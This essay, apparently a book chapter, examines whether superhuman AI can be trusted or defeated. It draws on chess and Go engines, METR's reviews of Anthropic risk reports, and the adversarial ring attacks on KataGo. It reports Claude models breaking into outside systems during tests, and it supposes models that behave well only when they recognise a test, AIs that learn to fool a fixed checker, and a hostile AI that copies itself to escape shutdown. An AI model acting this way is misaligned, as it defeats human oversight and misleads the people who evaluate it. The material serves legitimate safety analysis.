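A failure rate of up to 0.03% is negligible for a chess engine, but it would allow up to 3,000 failures a day for an AI that answers ten million medical questions a day. Lowering this limit to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, and a single failure among them would raise it to nearly five in three million. If one failure could be a catastrophe, people can't safely collect a record this way and have to test the AI in simulations or on less dangerous tasks.

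The calculation assumes that real use resembles the tests. Suppose 1% of the questions in real use are of a kind that never came up in testing, and the system gets a fifth of those wrong. Those questions alone produce an overall failure rate of 0.2%, nearly seven times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. Chess engines mostly avoid this problem because people use them for the task they were tested on, but a general AI is useful largely because people can give it work that nobody has tried before.

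The other assumption is that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use, which can fail if a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model recognises 96% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 400 of 10,000 clean tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The limit then rises from 0.03% to 3/400, or 0.75%. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results can put a limit on how often it would misbehave in real use.

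Real use gives evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR based its confidence that the risk was low partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Its main disagreement with the report was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. Weeks of public use can reveal a model that often causes obvious trouble, but they are poor evidence about one that would misbehave only on rare occasions when it had much to gain.

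A clean record also counts only if someone would have noticed the failures. When a chess engine loses, everyone can see the result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how much harder it is to notice failures in a general AI. During cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had meant to keep offline, Claude models broke into real outside systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth in August while gathering material for METR.

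Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four serious incidents and no others. That is reassuring, but it depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other versions of itself. If reviewers catch only a share d of failures, a clean record over n cases puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/(dn) instead of 3/n, so missing half the failures doubles the limit.

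### Teams of humans and engines

If a machine's record can't show whether to trust it, an obvious precaution is to have a person check its work. People have tried this in chess for almost 30 years. When Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he suspected that a strong human player had secretly helped the computer. Anicker points out that this suspicion made sense at the time, because engines calculated brilliantly but were weak at long-term planning, so a grandmaster could have made Deep Blue stronger.

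Kasparov soon began promoting "advanced chess", in which each player uses an engine during the game. Freestyle tournaments allowed any combination of players and machines. Two American amateurs using ordinary computers won a famous one in 2005, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were skilled at deciding which positions to give to which engine and when to distrust its answer. According to Barak and Edelman, teams of humans and engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s.

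The human share of the work has since shrunk. Anicker quotes a former challenger for the world title, who said in 2024 that about ten years earlier they would have faced a supercomputer without fear if they had a laptop and their own knowledge. Now they were unsure whether they could add anything even as the supercomputer's partner. Anicker believes the change came with neural-network engines, which overtook people at judging positions and planning long-term, the last parts of the game where humans had been better.

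Barak and Edelman note that there seems to have been no major advanced chess tournament since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner would be superfluous. But organisers might have lost interest for other reasons. Correspondence chess provides better evidence because it is still active, its governing body allows engines, and players have days to think about each move. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so a person with an engine evidently can't do much to beat another person with an engine.

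These draws don't quite prove that the human contributes nothing. If both sides play well enough to avoid losing, one may still choose slightly better moves without changing the result. A clearer test would be to enter engines without human partners in the same tournaments, with the same thinking time, and see whether they score worse.

Human review can do harm when the machine is much better than the reviewer. Suppose an engine makes 10,000 moves, of which 100 are mistakes. A strong player reviews them all and replaces half of the mistakes with good moves, but also distrusts 5% of the 9,900 good moves and replaces those with bad ones. This removes 50 mistakes and adds 495, so 545 of the final moves are bad instead of 100. The review would help only if the player overruled fewer than about 0.5% of the good moves.

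Outside chess, the harm done by each kind of mistake may be very different. If a missed error did ten times as much damage as a needless correction, the same clumsy reviewer would just about be worth having. The reviewer can also do something less drastic than overruling the machine, such as ordering another test before an operation. And a person may notice something missing from the machine's input, for instance that the scan belongs to a different patient.

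For similar reasons, Kahneman and Klein agree that people should go on supervising algorithms that replace human judgement, in case conditions change. They also warn of "automation bias", the tendency of operators to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Someone who has seen one error in 10,000 cases will find it hard to read the next case carefully.

Commentators in Anicker's study who look at the engine's evaluation bar before forming an opinion can't provide an independent check on the engine. A hospital could avoid the same problem by asking doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This takes more of the doctors' time, and it helps only as long as doctors who disagree with the AI are right often enough to make the disagreements worth investigating.

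In a 2023 essay for Persuasion, Francisco Toro argued that chess engines had made the best human players far better than any earlier generation, and that AI would do the same for lawyers, doctors and engineers. He expected people to still be doing these jobs a generation later, after preparing extensively with AI. Engines have helped chess players improve, but players still make their own moves in tournaments because the rules forbid them to consult an engine. Those rules keep the contest interesting, and a hospital would have no such reason to stop a surgeon from consulting a better adviser during an operation.

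Anicker makes a related distinction between chess and radiology. People watch chess because they care about the players, who suffer and make mistakes, so human chess can flourish however strong the engines get. In radiology, what matters is whether the diagnosis is right. One reader of Toro's essay reported a doctor's prediction that doctors will "specialize in taking responsibility". Taking responsibility could help if the doctor has the time and knowledge to refuse bad advice. Otherwise, it gives the hospital someone to blame without making the patient safer.

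### An AI adviser and an AI chief executive

Whether people can check an AI's work depends partly on what they ask it to do. Barak and Edelman describe an AI adviser that can explain each proposal and an AI chief executive that people have to follow blindly. People can also judge the adviser sooner, because a human leader decides on each proposal and then looks at the result. The individual steps of the chief executive's strategy may bring no visible progress, and the company benefits only if it follows the strategy to the end.

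An adviser produces much more evidence than a chief executive. If an adviser makes 300 suggestions in a year, each with a measurable result, the 3/n calculation roughly applies to its record. A chief executive that completes one ten-year strategy provides only one trial. With n = 1, the exact formula gives 1 − p = 0.05, so one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

Barak and Edelman doubt that company boards would accept an AI chief executive on these terms, since people can't even agree about human ones. Jack Welch of General Electric looked like a great success for years, but later many people changed their minds. A board might still take the risk if rival companies with AI chief executives were growing faster. To see whether boards would face that pressure, Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between a firm run entirely by AI and a firm with a human chief executive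 and AI engineers and advisers. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage, since they doubt that elaborate long-term strategies pay off.

A reader of their essay objected that an AI would need to find only one such strategy that worked. This is a fair objection to the idea that people are safe from a hostile AI, but it is little help to a board deciding whether to trust one. The board would have to distinguish the strategy that works from all the others that sound equally clever, and it can't wait ten years to see how each one turns out.

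An adviser's proposals can also add up to a bad result even when each one is reasonable, a risk that Barak and Edelman's contrast can obscure. A manager may approve 50 proposals in a row, each for a good reason, and end up with a company that depends on a single supplier, although nobody proposed that. Judging proposals one by one is safe only if somebody also checks their combined effect. An adviser with its own aims could choose which proposals to make and which to leave out, even if every explanation it gave were true.

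### Trust without understanding

In mathematics, people can accept an AI's work without understanding it or trusting the AI. Barak and Edelman note a general theme of theoretical computer science, that checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, it takes some effort to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Once somebody suggests 89 and 97, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, whether or not they trust the person who suggested it.

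A proof checker such as Lean extends this to long arguments. The proof has to be written in steps so small that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, if earlier steps have established "A" and "if A, then B", the rules allow "B" as the next step. The checker tests every step against the rules and rejects the proof if even one breaks them, so an AI can't hide a gap behind confident language or sheer length.

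A mathematician who has never read an AI's formal proof has to trust only the proof checker and the formal statement of the theorem, both far shorter than the proof, which may run to millions of lines. This is a stronger reason for trust than a chess engine's record, because an engine can still fail after ten thousand games without a failure, whereas a correct checker rules out errors in the proof it has accepted.

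The method works only for claims that people can state exactly. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI could help people build many more computer systems whose security is mathematically proven, which would protect against human hackers as well as hostile AI. A proof might show that a program never lets one customer read another's files. But no one knows how to write "this reform will be good for the country" as a formal statement, and if an AI wrote one, people would still have to judge whether it meant what they wanted.

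### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Without such proof that an AI's aims are good, companies and outside evaluators have to weigh several weaker kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, covers the risks from the company's own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide to the document for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". To support this rating, the *Risk Report* first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm without anyone noticing. It then turns to the evidence about their alignment and the safeguards that might stop them.

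METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

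Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no cuts. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had more access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. The company may have had good reasons, but readers have to take METR's word for much of what it saw. By contrast, a chess player who doubts Stockfish's analysis can download a rival engine and check the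 moves.

Chess players trust Stockfish more as it gets stronger because its advice gets better. METR accepts Anthropic's conclusion mainly for almost the opposite reason, that the models' capabilities are limited. Those limits are reassuring only because a weak system can't do much damage even if its aims are bad, so the reassurance fades as the models improve. Limited capabilities had also played a part a year earlier, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

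This reason seems to be getting weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic says its argument is limited because its models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and because relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models get larger. If that happens, the case for trusting the models will have to rest on the safeguards and alignment evidence that METR considered inadequate in October.

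## Do the defeats of superhuman Go programs show that a superintelligence could be beaten?

People who can't confirm that a powerful AI has good aims may hope that they could at least beat it. Go seemed to offer little support for this hope. Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, later called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". But *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports that in 2022 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, defeated KataGo, an open-source program even stronger than AlphaGo. Pelrine belonged to a research team that had trained a second program to find KataGo's weaknesses, and had learned the winning trick from that program's games.

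### Why self-play can leave a weakness

The exploitability of a fixed strategy is how much the best possible opponent gains against it, compared with perfect play by both sides. If σ is the fixed strategy and τ is the opponent's strategy,

exploitability(σ) = max_τ u(τ, σ) − v

Here u(τ, σ) is the opponent's average score, max_τ selects the opponent that scores most, and v is what the opponent would score if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, then v is 0. If someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. That opponent's average score of 0.25 is the strategy's exploitability. Playing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

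An Elo rating is based on the opponents a player has actually faced, so it doesn't measure exploitability, which depends on the opponent that would do best against the player, even if nobody has built it yet.

Self-play can leave weaknesses in a program, even though the opponent immediately uses whatever the program discovers, because training can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if a program always plays rock, a new version trained to beat it will play paper, the next will play scissors, and the one after that will play rock again. Each version beats the one before it, so the program appears to improve steadily, but every version is as exploitable as the last. Mathematicians have proved that an idealised form of self-play, in which each player responds to the whole history of earlier play, doesn't get stuck in this cycle. A real Go program sees only a tiny fraction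 of the possible games, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many to compute a program's exploitability exactly. Researchers estimate it by holding the program fixed and training an attacker against it until the attacker stops improving. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this procedure to several training methods and reports that a player trained on its own was easier to exploit than almost all the players trained against an opponent, so training against opponents does help. But these estimates tend to be too low, because a better attacker might have won more.

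### How an attacker beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo in this way in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learns by self-play with a method based on AlphaZero's, and its training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one specialised chip. The team had a frozen copy of the program, and their attacker could run its network on any position as often as needed but couldn't read its parameters.

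The attacker, called an adversarial policy, began with random parameters. It trained against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own side of each game, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first the attacker would have lost every game to the full program, so it started against an old, weak version and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Later the team also let KataGo search more.

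This produced two very different strategies. In Go, players take turns placing stones to control more of the board, and the game ends when both pass. The first attacker secured one corner and left a few stranded stones in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed too early, and the attacker ended the game by passing as well. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, territory doesn't count while enemy stones remain in it, so the attacker won. It won this way in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo.

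This is close to a technicality, since two human players would normally agree that the stranded stones were dead and remove them. When the team barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired program with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, found a more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of connected stones, then captures the whole ring by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's network evaluates these positions so poorly that its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

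KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it runs 4,096 simulations a move, about five times as many as AlphaZero used in training. The attacker, which used only 600 simulations a move, won 95.7% of 1,052 games with KataGo at 4,096. Perfect play by both sides would earn each half the points if they took each colour equally often, so these results put KataGo's exploitability at about 0.46 or more, out of a possible 0.5. KataGo did better with more search, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo ran ten million simulations a move, which would take over an hour a move on a very good home computer. The team could play only 50 games at that setting.

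The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, yet human amateurs beat the attacker. The results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such circles largely disappear from games like Go once the players are strong enough.

Pelrine then studied the attacker's games and used the ring strategy without computer assistance. Pelrine won more than 90% of the games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with a head start that large would beat practically any opponent.

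Other Go programs have the same weakness. The attacker, which had practised only on KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another program, ELF OpenGo. People have used the attack much more successfully against other programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it was running 100,000 simulations a move, and others have used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Tencent's FineArt and a program called Sai. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate team that trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the replica ran 800 simulations a move.

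### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old attacker lost all 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations a move. But after more training, the attacker used a variation of the same strategy to win 47% of its games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move.

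Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether a more determined defence would work. Go should be an easy case, because the programs are much better than people and it is easy to teach a beginner to avoid the ring attack. The team tried three defences and trained new attackers against each.

One defence was KataGo's own training on special positions, which by December 2023 had run for more than twice as long. A new attacker beat this defence with a trick that didn't involve rings. In this "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a place where it then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The sacrifice leads to disaster even though KataGo had been trained with the rule in force. Ring attacks also still worked. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that a new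 ring attacker won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 simulations and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's lead developer added examples of both tricks to the training in February 2024, but another ring attacker beat the network from that May.

For another defence, the team ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained an attacker to beat KataGo, then trained KataGo against that attacker. The final KataGo beat every attacker it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the final KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations a move, even though about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

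The remaining defence was to change the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's creator had suggested that this made large rings hard to judge. The team therefore trained a Go program based on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players but was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

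| Defence | Simulations a move by the defender | Attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| Special positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | Ring, fresh attacker | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | 4,096 | Ring, same fresh attacker | 4% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | Ring, attacker from the last round | 42% |
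| Transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

The arms race did make KataGo harder to beat. The win rate of the attacker that took little computing to train fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much, so anyone who needed a safer program could have made it somewhat safer by giving it more computing time. The attacker that won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations took 26% as much computing to train as its victim. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes little computing. Most of the computing goes into finding new attacks to train on, which took 18 times as much as training the defender.

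Their experiment also shows how easily people can mistake a poor attack for a good defence. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did rather badly, so KataGo appeared to have become safer. But the attacker from the last round beat all the versions of KataGo from those rounds, even when they searched deeply. The earlier attackers had probably settled on an inferior strategy and stopped improving.

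### KataGo in 2026

In an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, KataGo's creator, David Wu, said the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a neural network reliable in all such positions.

Wu's explanation starts from a shortcut that human players also use. A group of stones is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, since the opponent can't fill both at once. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. In a ring, however, two eyes that fail this test can both be real. People usually learn the exception from a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation. The number of variations grows quickly with the size of the ring,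 the number of empty points around each group and the number of groups fighting at once, so some rare combination is always missing from its training.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. In August 2026, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, from the analysis service AI Sensei, reported that the new networks were significantly stronger at the same speed and misread fewer complicated fights. But higher average strength had not protected the earlier networks from attack. Tseng and colleagues had already beaten one transformer, and they mention a hybrid design that resisted ring positions better but was not immune. Training a new attacker against the new networks would be a fair test of whether they are safer.

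KataGo has also lost a match to a human who didn't use a ring attack. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the top-ranked player in the world, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, winning the deciding game by 11½ points. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse estimates that this head start is worth about 18 points and notes that FineArt wins around 90% of its games against professionals when it gives them the same advantage.

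The conditions favoured Shin in other ways. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he had five hours for the game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Morse adds that the organisers had turned down some of the features that help KataGo when it gives a handicap. The result is therefore much like the handicap chess matches against Leela, and it provides little evidence about KataGo's worst-case behaviour.

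Preparation can help a weaker player. In the second game, Shin played through a long, extremely complicated opening sequence without a mistake because he had memorised answers he learned from KataGo. Morse explains that KataGo isn't told that its opponent is human, and it isn't designed to allow for someone who has memorised a whole fight. But knowledge of an opponent can also mislead. In the first game, KataGo opened with a strange move, and Shin took this as a sign that it was playing to exploit him, so he defended too cautiously and lost.

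### A high average and a bad worst case

A program's flaws can be invisible in its results and still be fatal. Suppose that one ordinary game in 100,000 contains a ring that KataGo misjudges, and that it loses each of those games. Repairing the flaw would raise its average score by only 0.00001 points a game. By the rule of two standard errors, the number of games needed to detect this comes from

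2 × 0.5/√n = 0.00001, so n = 10,000,000,000

As far as Wang and colleagues know, people had used KataGo for three years without discovering its weakness to rings of stones. A programmer would need ten billion ordinary games to notice that the weakness had been fixed, but an attacker that can steer nearly every game into a ring will nearly always win.

This lesson also applies outside games, probably more strongly. A general AI takes in far more kinds of input than a Go program, so its developers can test a much smaller share of them. Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. A superintelligence might have fewer such flaws than KataGo, but its skill alone would be poor evidence that it had none.

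The same kind of weakness can harm people when they use one AI to supervise another. Suppose a company uses an AI checker to review a second AI's work, and rewards the second AI during training when the checker approves. The checker stays fixed, the second AI can submit work millions of times, and training reinforces whatever the checker approves. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker under nearly the same conditions, except that here nobody intends an attack. The second AI could learn to produce some unusual kind of bad work that the checker approves, even if the checker is better than any human at judging ordinary work.

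The checker's confidence would not reveal its mistake, just as KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% while it was losing. A checker from another company might have the same weakness, since several Go programs built by different teams did. Updating the checker would help against tricks that somebody had already noticed. Having people review a sample of the approved work would probably also help, even if they are worse judges overall. An amateur can beat the program that beats KataGo, because that program plays Go badly in ways a person can see. Human review would not help if the bad work also looked good to people.

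### What the attacker had that people may not

Wang and colleagues' attacker had several advantages that people may lack in a conflict with a general AI. First, it had a frozen copy of its victim. An AI's developers also have frozen copies, because they keep saved versions that they can run as often as they like. Outsiders usually don't, although Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could practise on an open system and then use the same attack on a closed one.

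Testing a copy of KataGo is more informative than testing a copy of a general AI. KataGo can't recognise a test, so a weakness found in the laboratory will also be there in a real game. A general AI that recognised a test might hide a weakness or fake one, and people who relied on the result would discover the error only when they faced the real system.

The attacking program could also lose as many games as it took to learn how to win. Its first games were hopeless, but each loss used only a little electricity. If people tried to shut down a hostile AI and failed, it might copy itself elsewhere or cut off their access, and they would not get thousands more attempts. They could practice in a simulation, but that would help only if the AI behaved there as it would in reality.

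Every game also gave the attacker a chance to reach the weakness. Kujur's attacker had to take legal actions away from its victim, but the one that beat KataGo only placed stones and passed like any other player. KataGo had to keep answering, since a Go program can't leave the game or ask for help with a suspicious position. A general AI could refuse to read a message from its opponents, or have another system read it first.

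Finally, KataGo did not detect the attack or learn from it. Without search, the repaired version lost to the ring attacker in all 1,048 test games, and its parameters were the same in the last game as in the first. A human player would have become suspicious of rings after two or three defeats. A general AI with a memory could do the same, and if many copies were running, one could warn the others. Tseng and colleagues propose a similar defence for Go, which updates the program while the attacker is still learning.

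The language models that people use now normally keep the same parameters between updates, and a model with no record of earlier conversations can fall for the same trick in each new one. The attack on KataGo is a better guide to such a model than to an AI that learns continuously from its opponents.

### Fortresses

Even a weakness that is never fixed may not help a program's opponents much. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues this using a type of chess position called a fortress, in which the side with fewer pieces has blocked every way through. In the essay's example, White has extra pieces but nothing useful to do with them, and Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Someone who has just learned the rules can see this, but Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which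 allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

The essay gives another example of this fault, from a practice puzzle. Its author and a friend submitted an answer that led to a fortress, and the engine marked it wrong. When they played through the engine's own line, the engine's evaluation eventually fell to a draw. According to the essay, Leela does no better on such positions.

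Stockfish nevertheless wins almost every game against any human, and its team reports that it consistently wins engine championships. The essay concludes that an AI could likewise fail at some tasks people find easy and still defeat humans in a struggle for control of the future.

According to a reader's reply, the fault has survived because Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of test games, and detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra code. The reader thinks somebody could fairly easily make a version that handled fortresses but was slightly weaker overall. The essay's author agrees that this fault is probably fixable, but suspects a deeper one, which is that engines evaluate a position piece by piece, whereas people see it as a whole.

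Fortresses and rings are both blind spots in superhuman programs, but rings do far more damage because an opponent can bring them about more often and gains more from each one. If a grandmaster builds a fortress against Stockfish in one game out of 50 and draws it, the fortress is worth half a point in 50 games, or 0.01 points a game. The ring attacker scored about 0.96 points a game because it could bring about a ring almost every time, and a captured ring decides the game.

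The essay is therefore right that a list of things an AI does badly is little comfort. To be reassured, people would have to know that they could trigger at least one of those failures and that it would be decisive. An AI that misread some diagrams might be as dangerous as one that read them all, but an AI that could be tricked into revealing its passwords might be quite easy to stop. KataGo's defeats make it harder to assume that every flaw will be harmless, since nobody would have guessed from its playing record that it had a decisive one.

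### Using a weakness in a general AI

To use a weakness in a general AI, people would have to find it in advance. They could train other AI systems to search for it, as Wang and colleagues did, and the developers could do this best because they have the saved copies of the AI. Inspecting the network is unlikely to be enough on its own. Wang and colleagues traced the ring problem to a few parts of one layer in KataGo's network by comparing positions with and without a ring, so they already had to know what to look for. The search would also have to use an AI that would report what it found.

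The weakness would then have to remain unrepaired until people needed it, which ordinary good practice makes less likely. A company that discovers a serious flaw will normally repair it, because criminals could use it and customers could run into it by accident. KataGo's developers began training against rings within months of the first attack. A later model might learn about the flaw from a published paper, but if researchers kept it secret, outside experts couldn't check whether it still worked. A capable AI might also find and repair its own weaknesses by attacking copies of itself, although nine rounds of a similar process left KataGo vulnerable.

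People would also need a chance to use such a trick. In Go the attacker always gets to play, but a trick that depends on showing an AI a particular message is useless if the AI has stopped reading messages from people. The trick would also have to do enough damage to every copy that mattered before the AI adapted. People might have an advantage here, since identical copies share their flaws and one successful method could stop all of them at once.

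If people had an even chance of meeting each of these conditions, and the chances were independent, a given weakness would work one time in eight. With ten such weaknesses, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%

The numbers are invented, and assuming independence is much too generous, because a single event, such as the AI moving to computers that people can't reach, could make all ten useless at once. People's chances are therefore best while they still decide what the AI reads, which computers it runs on and whether it keeps its memory from one day to the next.
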